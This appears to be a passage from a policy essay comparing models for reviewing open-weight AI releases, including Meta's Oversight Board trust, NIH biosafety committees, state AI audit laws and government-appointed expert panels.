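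A coalition of more than 250 rights advocates, fact-checkers and other groups called on the members to resign together, as most of Axon's board had done in 2022. The members stayed and promised to examine the changes through their cases. In April 2025 they publicly criticised Meta for making the changes "hastily". Meta answered, as the rules required, but declined to commit to any substantive change, according to Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'*. By staying, the members kept their power over individual posts and their right to a public reply, but they did not get the earlier policy restored.

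In 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year, had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop funding it after that. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board. In 2024 Meta had committed at least $30 million a year for three years. The reported cut came within that period, but it may not have taken funding below the minimum.

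Platformer attributes the cuts to Meta's need to save money for AI infrastructure, its shift from human to automated moderation, and the departure of Nick Clegg, the executive who had championed the board. For a release panel, these reasons might be more worrying than punishment for the board's criticism in 2025, because rules that protect members from retaliation do not help when the company has lost interest.

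In the autumn of 2025 the board opened talks with Meta about advising AI companies, which would have given it a second source of income. Some of those companies had privately signalled interest. In April 2026 Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reported that Meta had so far declined to move forward. The work would require changes to the board's governing documents, which Meta must approve. Meta had readily agreed to amendments when the trust wanted to fund a new body for settling content disputes in Europe, but this time the board wanted to work with Meta's competitors. Board members have received confidential briefings from Meta for years, and Engadget's source questioned how they would protect that information. That concern is reasonable, but it also means that a panel may become harder to share between developers as it learns more about one of them.

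On 28 May the board announced that Meta would pay another $13 million to keep it running through 2028, CNA reported. That is less than half the minimum annual funding Meta promised in 2024. Carozza, the board's co-chair, wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that Meta had also renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases and respond to recommendations. The announcement did not settle whether the board could work for AI companies.

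The board has since addressed those companies uninvited. In July it published findings that leading AI models might be restricting free expression. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) covered this as an attempt to extend the board's influence beyond Meta. Nossel returned to the theme in September in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026). On 1 October the board published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). Its charter gives it no authority over these developers. There has been no public sign that Meta has agreed to the amendments.

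### What an irrevocable trust protects

Under the trust's deed, neither Meta nor any other donor can revoke the trust or reclaim what they gave. Meta can swap the trust's assets for others of equal value, but this right exists for tax reasons and doesn't reduce the trust's value. The trustees approve the budget, and the charter bars anyone from withholding board members' pay because of how they ruled. When the board criticized Meta's new policies in April 2025, Meta could not respond by cutting off the money already in the trust.

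The next payment has no such protection. Under the deed, nobody has to contribute more, apart from narrow exceptions. Meta agreed in the bylaws to fund at least the first six years in advance, and it put in $130 million to do so, according to Lawfare. After that, Meta decides on each new payment by reading the trust's annual reports and judging how effective the board has been, even though the board reviews Meta's own decisions.

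A trust of this kind therefore protects a board best just after a large payment, and less as the money runs out. Members who rule on cases in 2028 will know that Meta is deciding about funding for 2029. A release panel could reduce this problem with rolling payments, where the developer must always fund the third year from now. The developer could still stop paying, but the panel would keep working for two more years and could say publicly what had happened.

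An endowment would solve the problem more completely, but a board that costs $30 million a year would need $750 million to live off the income at a 4 percent annual return. A panel that reviewed a handful of models could be much smaller, although expert testing is expensive. The Oversight Board's trust could not easily become an endowment, because its deed requires it to keep its cash in a fund of US government securities unless Meta agrees otherwise.

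The trust also does not guarantee that the board will have important work to do. Users can keep sending appeals, but only Meta can refer its own hard cases or request opinions on new policies. It can stop doing both without taking any money out of the trust.

The mandate also depends on Meta. The trust exists for "content governance" on online platforms, which could cover another social network but hardly a decision about model weights. The trustees need Meta's consent to amend the deed or the charter, form another company, or move the money to a similar trust. Platformer described the option of a break with Meta, after which the trust would create a new entity to serve other technology companies. As the deed is written, Meta would have to approve the new entity too.

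A veto over amendments has a legitimate use, since it stops trustees from spending a donor's money on something the donor never agreed to support. But the founder of a release panel could limit its veto from the start, with a deed that lets the panel accept other developers as clients and review new kinds of model without asking the founder each time.

### What would have to change for weights

The Oversight Board mostly acts after a post has been published. In September 2026 it ruled on two AI-generated videos, as Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026) reported. One falsely showed a Scottish politician making remarks about refugees. Meta had left it up, partly because none of its trusted partners had flagged it. After the ruling, Meta said it would take the video down, and it had 60 days to answer the board's wider recommendations. The video had already harmed the politician, but the ruling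 could still stop Facebook from showing it. The board can also restore a post that Meta wrongly removed.

The panel would have to rule before the weights are published, so it could not depend on appeals from outsiders, who may not know that a release is planned. If it relied on referrals from the developer, it would have the same gap as the Stanford board, whose reviews begin only when the developer wants one. The charter would have to require the developer to submit every model above a stated level of capability, early enough for the panel to test it.

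The developer would also have to keep the weights private until the panel has ruled. Meta is free to act while a case is pending, which does limited damage when the case concerns a post. Under the same clause, a developer could publish the weights on the first day of the review and leave the panel nothing to decide.

Such a standstill is tolerable only if the panel works quickly. Raschka found a gap of about six months between the best closed models and one of the newest open ones, so a developer that waited six months for a decision could miss most of its model's useful life. The board's 30-day limit for urgent cases is a better starting point, provided that testing begins before the 30 days do. The charter must also specify what happens if the panel misses its deadline. If the model is then approved by default, the developer gains by handing over its evidence late, but if the release is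 blocked, a slow panel can forbid a model without giving a reason. One compromise is to start the review period only when the developer has delivered everything on an agreed list.

The Oversight Board's binding power is the hardest feature to carry over to a panel on open-weight releases, because Meta agreed to be bound only on individual cases, where a single ruling has little effect on the company. Meta kept the final say on large policy questions and exercised it in January 2025. Whether to publish a leading model's weights is one of those large questions. The Board could order Meta to remove a fake video that someone made with Muse Spark 1.2 and posted on Facebook, but it has no say over whether Meta publishes that model's weights.

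## A local committee under public rules: the institutional biosafety committee as a model

US research institutions must keep an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) to review work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids (DNA or RNA that scientists have recombined or made artificially), including work that modifies viruses. The institution appoints the committee, but a government agency writes the committee's rules. Meta, by contrast, wrote the charter of its Oversight Board and has to agree to any change in it. Scientists can't start the riskier experiments until the IBC approves them, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding.

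### Who sits on the committee

The rules come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, which issued the first version nearly 50 years ago. If an institution receives NIH money for this kind of research, the rules cover all such research there, including projects the NIH doesn't fund.

The NIH Guidelines (2024) require an institutional biosafety committee to have at least five members who together can judge the safety of the work and identify risks to public health or the environment. At least two members, who might be local health officials, must represent the surrounding community and have no tie to the institution other than serving on the committee. Some research calls for particular expertise. For example, an institution with a high-containment laboratory must appoint a biological safety officer, who sits on the committee.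 Members can't help review a project they work on or have a direct financial interest in, though they can answer the committee's questions about it.

The institution chooses the members and may set the committee's procedures. NIH approves the membership and receives an annual roster with biographical sketches, so the institution could not easily fill the committee with people who know nothing about biology. But the membership rules do not limit the institution's power to remove a member whose decisions it dislikes.

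### Which experiments have to wait

The scientist who leads a project makes the first risk assessment, starting from the organism's risk group, which ranges from 1 (no disease in healthy adults) to 4 (serious or lethal disease, usually with no treatment or prevention). The scientist then considers what the experiment would do to the organism and proposes a level of containment, meaning the physical barriers and working practices that keep it in the laboratory. The committee makes its own assessment and checks the facilities, the procedures and the staff's training. NIH sorts experiments into six tiers according to who must approve them.

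| Who must approve before work starts | Example |
|---|---|
| The NIH director and the committee, after at least 15 days of public comment | Giving a microbe drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally, if this could make a disease harder to control |
| NIH's science policy office and the committee | Making the genes for extremely potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin |
| The committee and any regulators concerned | Putting recombinant genetic material into human research participants |
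| The committee | Modifying organisms from risk groups 2 to 4, or growing more than 10 litres of culture |
| Nobody, but the scientist must notify the committee on starting | Work whose components all come from harmless microbes |
| Nobody | Exempt work, such as copying a sequence exactly as it exists in nature |

If the Guidelines do not explicitly cover an experiment, the committee may not authorise it until NIH has set its containment level. The committee also generally needs NIH's approval to lower containment below the level the Guidelines prescribe.

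NIH has moved some work to lower tiers of review over time. In 2018 it proposed to end its own committee's review of experiments that transfer genes into people, and the current Guidelines leave the biosafety review of these experiments to the IBC at the trial site.

If an institution does not comply, NIH can suspend, limit or end its funding for the project concerned and for other recombinant research at the institution. It can take these steps against the other research even if the offending project had no NIH money. NIH can also require its own advance approval for every recombinant project at the institution.

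### The case for a local committee

The best argument for this design is that the committee does not have to rely on the institution's goodwill. Axon could bypass its ethics board and face only some bad press, but a university that bypassed its IBC would put many other scientists' grants at risk. Its managers therefore have a reason to support the committee against a famous researcher who wants to start early.

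A national rulebook also makes it harder for institutions to compete by being lax. A scientist who moves to another NIH-funded university faces the same tiers there, although the two committees may still disagree, since NIH concedes that risk assessment "is ultimately a subjective process". The rulebook specifies in advance which work needs review, so a researcher cannot choose whether to involve the committee, whereas a developer could under the Stanford proposal.

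Local members know things that a national panel would struggle to learn from a file, such as how well a laboratory trains its staff. The arrangement is also probably cheap, because the committee draws mostly on people who already work at the institution. The tiers reserve the committee's time for riskier experiments, and a national body has to examine only the most serious or novel cases.

### What outsiders can learn about performance

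The committees' powers are much easier to establish than how well they use them. For most of their history, anyone who wanted to read a committee's minutes had to ask the institution for them. NIH changed this in a notice of 28 March 2025, which University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) summarised. Institutions must now post the approved minutes of every meeting held on or after 1 June 2025, with any permitted redactions. The new requirements also cover rosters, which give every member's name and role, according to CITI Program's *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight with New IBC Requirements*. Institutions don't have to post older minutes but must still provide them on request.

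Posted minutes let outsiders count how often a committee meets and how often it refuses a project or asks for changes. But a low refusal rate could mean either that the committee approves whatever it receives or that the safety officer talks scientists out of bad plans before the meeting. A better check would compare what the committee approved with what later went wrong in the same laboratories. Institutions already report significant accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days, but the public has had to get those reports through freedom-of-information requests.

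NIH is now rewriting all of the rules. It began a "modernization initiative" in September 2025 and published a draft policy in August 2026. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, the preparation consisted of six regional listening sessions, meetings with professional groups and more than 200 comments. Such consultation can show what people in the field find burdensome or vague, but it doesn't measure how often committees miss a danger.

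The draft's contents are indirect evidence of where NIH thinks oversight is weak. In NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the agency proposes that:

- the rules cover all biohazards that could harm people, including natural pathogens, where the Guidelines cover only work with recombinant or synthetic material;
- each institution give NIH a written assurance of compliance, which NIH must approve at least every four years;
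- a committee's approval of a project expire after three years at most;
- institutions notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours or as soon as they learn of them, and post all incident reports online, including those too minor to send to NIH;
- committees use a standard template for minutes, which NIH (2026) says in its table of changes is meant to ensure "consistency and information quality".

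The draft would also reduce the committee's workload by letting one or a few members approve lower-risk work on its behalf. A separate data centre would collect voluntary reports of near misses, and NIH would not use them for enforcement unless someone had caught an infection or something had escaped into the environment.

Committees would still need at least five members, including two from outside the institution. Institutions would have to disclose whether an outside party administers their committee. A commercial firm in that role has an obvious reason to keep its client happy, as commercial IRBs do. Disclosure would at least let people compare externally administered committees with those that institutions run themselves.

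NIH took comments on the draft policy until 19 October. It planned to publish the final policy in the autumn (*Biosafety Modernization Initiative*, 2026). Under the draft, the policy would take effect six months after publication, so the 2024 Guidelines still applied at the end of 2026.

### When the question is whether to do the research at all

An IBC mostly decides how scientists can do an experiment safely, while separate US rules cover whether they should do it. These rules concern dual-use research, which is legitimate work that someone could misuse, and gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. The rules have changed a lot since President Trump issued an executive order on the subject in May 2025.

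The order led funders to pause projects that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" research. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) counts 40 paused projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the other paused work, on antibodies, had no direct connection to a pathogen. Modifying the tuberculosis bacterium normally requires an IBC's approval, so a local committee had presumably already approved some of these projects.

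The permanent rules, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), followed in July 2026 and replaced a 2024 policy on dual-use research and pathogens that could cause pandemics. They bar federal funding for seven kinds of experiment. Borderline projects can be funded only after a risk-benefit analysis and review by both the institution and an independent body that serves the whole government, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. Previously, the agencies that funded such research reviewed it themselves, as 虎嗅网 notes. Lead scientists must state in writing whether their work falls under the ban. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* reports that a false statement can lead to a loss of eligibility for federal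 life-science funds for up to five years.

The new policy also changes which research the rules cover. The old rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens, which are easy to apply but miss anything new. The new rules apply to research on any biological agent if the work could produce certain harmful outcomes. This covers more dangerous research, but scientists may not know in advance whether their own work is included. 虎嗅网 quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, as saying the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thought it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research.

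AI models that work on biology fall largely outside both sets of rules. The virologist Wain-Hobson explains in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the July policy applies to computer work that results in a dangerous biological agent. Purely computational work is allowed unless it involves a foreign entity that the government has listed as a concern. The White House will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A laboratory that used a model to design a virus would need approval before making the virus, but the model's developer could apparently publish the weights without asking any committee.

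### A committee at each developer

DeepMind has had something close to a local review committee for a biological model, though it was the company's own. Schuett and colleagues mention that this Institutional Review Committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. An IBC is a closer match for open weights than the IRB they use as a comparison, because an IBC considers danger to people who have no part in the research.

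Under the IBC model, a government or standards body would write one rulebook, and every developer above a certain size would set up a committee that follows it. Each committee would include specialists in the dangers posed by the developer's models, such as virologists or computer security experts, and some members from outside the company. Because the committee would sit inside the developer, it could start work during a model's training and would need less time at the end.

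The membership rules would need to be stricter than NIH's. If three employees and two outsiders decide by majority, the employees can approve a release on their own. Conflicts of interest are also harder to avoid at a company, where staff may own shares that rise in value after a successful release. NIH relaxes its conflict-of-interest rule for companies that follow the Guidelines voluntarily, letting members other than the outsiders vote on projects in which they have a direct financial interest, as long as they do not work on them. It also lets a company pay someone to sit on the committee and still count that person as unaffiliated. An AI developer that adopted these terms could have a committee made up entirely of shareholders and people it pays. Requiring a majority of outsiders, or the consent of at least one outsider for any approval, would partly fix this.

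The rulebook would also need a written list of capability triggers that determine how much review a model gets. Here is one way to adapt NIH's tiers:

1. A model that is clearly weaker than existing open-weight models needs no review, though the developer notifies the committee.
2. A model needs the committee's approval if malicious fine-tuning brings it above a set score on tests of dangerous skills, such as writing exploits or planning work with pathogens.
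3. A model needs approval from both the committee and a national body if it would be the first open-weight model to pass a higher score, or if it has a dangerous capability that the list does not cover.

The third tier follows NIH's treatment of containment. Publishing weights resembles removing containment entirely, and NIH has mostly kept decisions about lowering containment for itself. Under its draft policy, NIH would review the first request to handle a dangerous organism at a lower containment level. Once NIH had agreed, committees could approve similar requests themselves. For AI, the national body would examine the first model at each new level of danger and leave equivalent later ones to the committees. This would keep the national body's caseload small, but a mistaken first approval would spread, because every committee could cite it.

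Triggers for review are harder to write for models than for microbes. A biologist usually knows which organism an experiment will use, but a developer learns what a model can do by testing it, and poor testing may miss the capability that would have triggered a review. Schuett and colleagues also call it extremely difficult to define how much risk is acceptable. The rulebook could reduce the testing problem by adding triggers that do not depend on dangerous-capability tests, such as the computing used in training, and by letting the committee run its own tests. NIH tells scientists to assume at first that a genetic sequence will work in its new host as it did in the old one. A release committee could likewise assume that users will remove every safeguard, unless the developer shows otherwise.

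Updating the list quickly enough may be the bigger problem. NIH took eleven months from announcing its initiative to publishing a draft, which is longer than the lag Raschka measured between closed and open models. NIH's current Guidelines partly address this by letting its policy office reclassify organisms and set containment for new kinds of experiment without the public notice that major changes require. An AI rulebook could keep the tiers and voting rules fixed but let a technical office revise the scores every few months.

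The analogy fails on deliberate release into the environment, which NIH's draft excludes altogether. An IBC deals with organisms that are supposed to stay inside the laboratory. It can inspect work in progress, and the laboratory can strengthen containment that proves too weak. A committee on weights would have to decide whether to release them, and it could attach conditions only beforehand.

### What could replace the grant

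The system depends on the threat of losing funding, and a privately financed AI company has no NIH grant to lose. The United States has not solved the same problem for private biology laboratories. NIH only encourages companies it does not fund to follow the Guidelines, and in its 2026 request for comment it asked how to get more of them to do so. The July 2026 policy also relies on federal funding. According to 虎嗅网, the administration plans to cover privately funded research through new legislation.

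Government purchasing is the nearest substitute for a grant. Agencies could buy AI services only from companies that keep a proper committee, and the condition could cover every model those companies publish, just as NIH's rules reach research that NIH does not fund. Agencies could also require the companies to certify that they had followed their committees' decisions. Mondaq warns universities that false certifications under the July policy could expose them to the False Claims Act, under which the government can sue those who defraud it. An AI vendor that certified falsely might face the same risk. These conditions would matter to developers with large federal contracts but would have little effect on those that sell nothing to the US government, which probably include most of the Chinese companies behind the leading open-weight models.

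Model-hosting sites could require proof of committee approval before accepting an upload. That would make an unapproved release less convenient and less visible, but the developer could still post the weights on its own site.

NIH can also take away an institution's right to approve its own projects, a sanction that might work better than a fine for AI developers. A company that published weights against its committee's decision would have to send every later release to the national body. Each review would take time, so the penalty would grow with the number of models the company wanted to publish. But the penalty would come too late for the first model, and unless a law or contract bound the company, it could ignore the national body too. The United States also has no obvious candidate for that body, given the troubles of its AI testing centre and the reported exemption of open weights from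 federal review.

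## Licensed private verifiers and auditors

A legislature can require AI developers to hire an outside reviewer, even if they take no government grants. In the full version of this design, the government licenses private firms to review AI companies and sets the goals of the reviews, and the firms decide how to meet them. In 2026 California and Illinois each adopted part of the design, and six AI companies promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors.

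### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They argued that regulation has to cope with AI's pace, complexity and global reach, and that the public sector cannot invent good methods for this quickly enough. They wanted to create "markets for regulation that attract money and talent to the problem". Such a market would work like this:

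1. The government decides what outcomes regulation must achieve, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident.
2. It licenses private regulators that it expects to be able to achieve them.
3. It requires companies that build or deploy AI to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators.
4. The regulators compete for clients, and each develops its own rules and tests.
5. The government checks the results, and a regulator whose clients miss the targets can lose its licence.

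A private regulator could change its tests without waiting for new legislation, and could pay enough to hire people who would otherwise work for an AI company. Clients could leave a regulator that was slow or needlessly expensive, so regulators would have a reason to look for better methods. Clark and Hadfield don't regard this as self-regulation, because the government sets the required outcomes. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) treats their proposal as one option in a range from complete self-governance to government mandates with penalties.

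Hadfield and Clark developed the proposal further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which they have since updated. They concede that regulatory markets won't work in all circumstances, but they want governments to add them to their options soon. They also note that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, came out in favour of a regulatory market in AI testing companies after long wanting to leave AI regulation to industry.

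Competition between private regulators could reward leniency. A developer about to publish a model's weights would like a fast, cheap review, but would like a favourable one even more. If it can switch regulators, it can choose the one most likely to approve the release. In theory, the threat of losing their licences stops regulators from offering easy approvals. That threat works best when failures are small and frequent, because the government can then compare accident rates among different regulators' clients. With open weights, a regulator could approve reckless releases for years before one led to a disaster, and revoking its licence then would not get the weights back. The government would need an earlier warning, perhaps from repeating a random sample of each regulator's tests.

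### The laws and the accord of 2026

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. One deals with verifiers (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), and the other sets up a registry of AI auditors (official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). Illinois had already enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). The White House accord followed on 29 September.

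| | California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Illinois (SB 315) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses reviewers? | A state agency designates verifiers and registers auditors | Nobody, but auditors need "demonstrated competence" | Nobody |
| Who selects the reviewer? | The company, if it wants an audit | The developer | Each company |
| Who pays? | The company may pay, at market rates | The developer | Presumably each company |
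| Which conflicts are barred? | Payment that depends on the result, dependence on the client, seeking a job with the client during the audit | Payment that depends on the result, a financial interest of either party in the other | The auditor must be "independent" |
| Can a bad finding stop a release? | No | No | No, though a board committee must see that problems are fixed |
| Are open-weight developers covered? | Yes, but no company has to have an audit | Yes, above set levels of computing and revenue | Only the six signatories |

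California's SB 813 comes closest to the licence that Clark and Hadfield proposed. An auditor can apply to the state's Government Operations Agency to become an independent verification organisation (IVO), submitting evidence of its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and decide how it will suspend or end a designation. It must consider, among other things, conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, lapses in cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on the auditor's competence. These factors mostly concern the auditor's conduct rather than what happens to the models it has passed, though the one on competence might apply to a firm that kept approving dangerous models.

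AB 1405 adds a broader requirement that, from 2029, anyone who sells or carries out a covered AI audit must register with the agency. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the state's attorney general. Registration mostly involves giving the agency information, so it gives a client less evidence of an auditor's ability than designation as an IVO would.

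Companies could already hire outside testers, as CIO Dive notes. Supporters of the two laws want a way to tell which testers are good. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, promised "independent, verified auditors and known standards" in a statement summarised in MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic funder and investor, called the bills a "thoughtful and durable framework" in June.

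The bills changed substantially before they were enacted. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a nonprofit, as the source of the bill and describes a plan for a new state commission on AI standards and safety. The final law gives the work to an existing agency instead. Earlier versions of AB 1405 barred an auditor from taking a job with a client within 12 months of an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed it in the previous 12 months. According to the official summary, which no longer mentions either ban, the enacted version prohibits auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a client during the audit, and from having any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An auditor could apparently still give a developer a favorable report and apply for a job there once the audit ends.

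No company has to use an IVO, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes his law as a voluntary framework. The main incentive to use one is legal. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a developer might buy one to help its defence. This incentive may be weaker for companies that publish weights. Open models are hard to trace, so victims would probably struggle to link a harm to one developer, and a developer that doesn't expect lawsuits has little reason to buy an audit for its defence.

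### The audit that Illinois requires

Illinois requires large developers to undergo annual compliance audits by an independent third party, a requirement that California left out. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies the Illinois Act as the first US law to require such audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the Act with the laws of California and New York, which generally rely on what developers report about themselves.

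The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A smaller company can publish an equally dangerous model without an audit, and so can a large company that trains one with less computing.

Above those thresholds, the Act clearly covers open weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which fairly describes posting weights online. The definition excludes access given mainly for researching, developing or evaluating the model. This exception makes sense for outside testers, but a developer might try to use it to post weights for anyone to download under a research-only licence.

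The Act also accounts for marginal risk by not counting a model's output towards catastrophic risk if substantially similar information is already publicly available from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite textbooks in its defence, but not a rival's open model that gives the same answers. This prevents each company from justifying its release by the last company's, but the audit may attribute to a new model some harm that people could already do with an old one.

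The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor gets access to all materials it reasonably needs, though the developer can require it to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

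The audits don't have to happen before a release, and the Act provides no procedure for delaying a release until an audit is finished. A developer that published four models between audits would get one report covering all of them, after people had been downloading the weights for months. The Act does require the developer to produce its own report, with a summary of its risk assessments, before or at the time of each deployment. Companies can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, the first fine is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for these fines.

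Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors. A developer could show that its Illinois auditor was competent by choosing a firm designated by California, which licenses auditors but does not require audits. SB 813 also tells the California agency to let companies reuse similar audits where practicable. However, California's registry may not yet exist during the first year of the Illinois audits.

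### The auditor in the White House accord

The accord asks each company for four layers of control. First, the company places internal controls on what a model can do and how it behaves, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Second, an internal team checks those controls. Third, an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems. Fourth, an external auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

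Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

The auditors might have little to do once a company publishes a model's weights. They can check whether the company's system for detecting misuse works on a hosted model, but when people run the weights on their own machines, the developer has no monitoring to audit. The auditors could still examine the tests done before release and the security of unpublished weights. For open models, the accord would be much more useful if it called for an auditor's report on each planned publication, so that the board committee had outside advice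 while it could still act on it.

The signatories left open the possibility of turning the four steps into law. If Congress enacted them, Illinois could let developers follow the federal rules instead of its own, but only if the federal rules required audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

### Antitrust protection in return for open weights

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, proposed independent risk evaluations as part of a plan to get more weights published. Leading American laboratories are asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbour so that they can cooperate against security threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, laboratories that claimed this protection would have to publish open-weight models on a schedule, once each model had passed its evaluation.

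The schedule is a response to competition with China. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 percent for American ones. The Manhattan Institute attributes this partly to the irregularity of American releases, which prevents software developers from planning around them. It admits that a suitable model must be good enough to beat the Chinese alternatives and safe enough to publish, without giving away too much of the laboratory's intellectual property. It believes that such models exist but that the range is narrow.

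An evaluator under this plan would have more power than an Illinois auditor, because a scheduled model could not be released until it passed the evaluation. The plan would not bind a laboratory that never claimed the protection, so that laboratory could keep publishing models without an evaluation.

The plan also creates an unusual conflict of interest. Developers normally want to pass a review, but a laboratory that feared distillation might prefer to fail if it could then keep the antitrust protection without releasing its weights. It could choose the strictest evaluator on the market, while a laboratory keen to publish could choose the most lenient. One remedy would be for a public body to assign the evaluators. The safe harbour would also need a rule for failed evaluations, such as requiring the laboratory to fix the problem and resubmit the model, or offer a weaker one, by a fixed date.

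### Checking conformity and judging a release

Under the theory of regulatory markets, an elected government should decide how much risk the public accepts, since that is a political question, and set the outcomes that models must meet. Expert private reviewers then determine whether a particular model meets them. Critics object that auditors check only whether a company followed the rules, not whether it should publish the model at all. This division of roles is a good answer to that objection, because a firm that decided for itself whether a release was good for society would be making a political decision without authority from voters.

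Supporters can add that an audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework may well cover the decision to release a model. Illinois requires developers to publish a framework that includes how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. If a company's framework rules out publishing the weights of models above a certain level of capability, and the company publishes them anyway, the auditor should report a deviation and the state can impose a fine.

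These audits depend on what the framework says, and in Illinois the developer writes it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, and an auditor can't find that a company has broken a promise to act "as appropriate" unless its conduct is outrageous. The scores measure written commitments rather than what companies do, and some companies have since revised their frameworks.

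The Illinois fines could make this worse. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague. The company can also weaken the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 describes two kinds of audit, one for compliance with state law and another against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted law limits covered audits to internal controls, processes or systems that are necessary for complying with state law. IVOs must still have expertise in assessing risk, and the agency has to convene working groups on standards that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups may produce better standards, but no government has yet set an outcome that a model must meet before a developer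 can publish its weights, which is the first step in Clark and Hadfield's scheme.

A legislature could set a risk limit for releasing models. For example, it could require a licensed verifier to maliciously fine-tune every large model before publication and certify that the result stays below a set score on tests of dangerous skills. Checking that a model meets the limit would then also decide whether it could be released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), co-written by staff of the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, recommends more conservative limits for open models than for closed ones.

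Even a good standard covers only the dangers its drafters thought of. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies made almost no commitment to look for unknown risks. If a verifier found a serious risk that the standard did not mention, it would have no rule to apply, and somebody with public authority would have to decide whether the release could go ahead.

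## Expert panels appointed by government

A government could also appoint the release panel itself, under a law that creates the panel, lists the models it must review and sets out what happens when it objects. The closest schemes and proposals so far fall short of this. Most of the US proposals of 2025 and 2026 leave the decision to an official or a judge. The European Union has a panel that can only issue alerts. China sends some AI projects to a second group of experts, but during development rather than before release.

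### The case for a panel created by law

Private review arrangements depend on the developer's cooperation. Axon stopped consulting its board, Meta decides how much more to pay into its trust, and a developer in Illinois picks its own auditor. A law requiring review would cover developers that would never have signed a charter, and they could not opt out after a ruling against them.

The legislature would set the panel's budget, so the company under review could not cut it. The panel could order a developer to hand over the model's weights and fine a developer that refused. It could then test the model with its own malicious fine-tuning and would not have to rely on the developer's account of such tests.

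A developer that thought a ruling was wrong could challenge it in court. This would protect developers from arbitrary decisions. It would also help the panel, because members would have to give good reasons for their rulings and could tell anyone who pressured them that a judge might review those reasons.

A government-appointed panel would owe its duty to the public. Most of the people a dangerous model could hurt have no contract with its developer, and neither do most of the researchers and small companies that would benefit from freely available weights. The panel could weigh the interests of both groups. Unlike a private verifier, it would also have a mandate from elected politicians to decide how much risk is acceptable.

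Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the public now relies on the discretion of a few executives. She accepts that Anthropic may have acted responsibly when it withheld its Mythos model over cybersecurity risks, but says the next chief executive might decide differently. She notes that drug companies, by contrast, must run clinical trials under rules that a public agency enforces.

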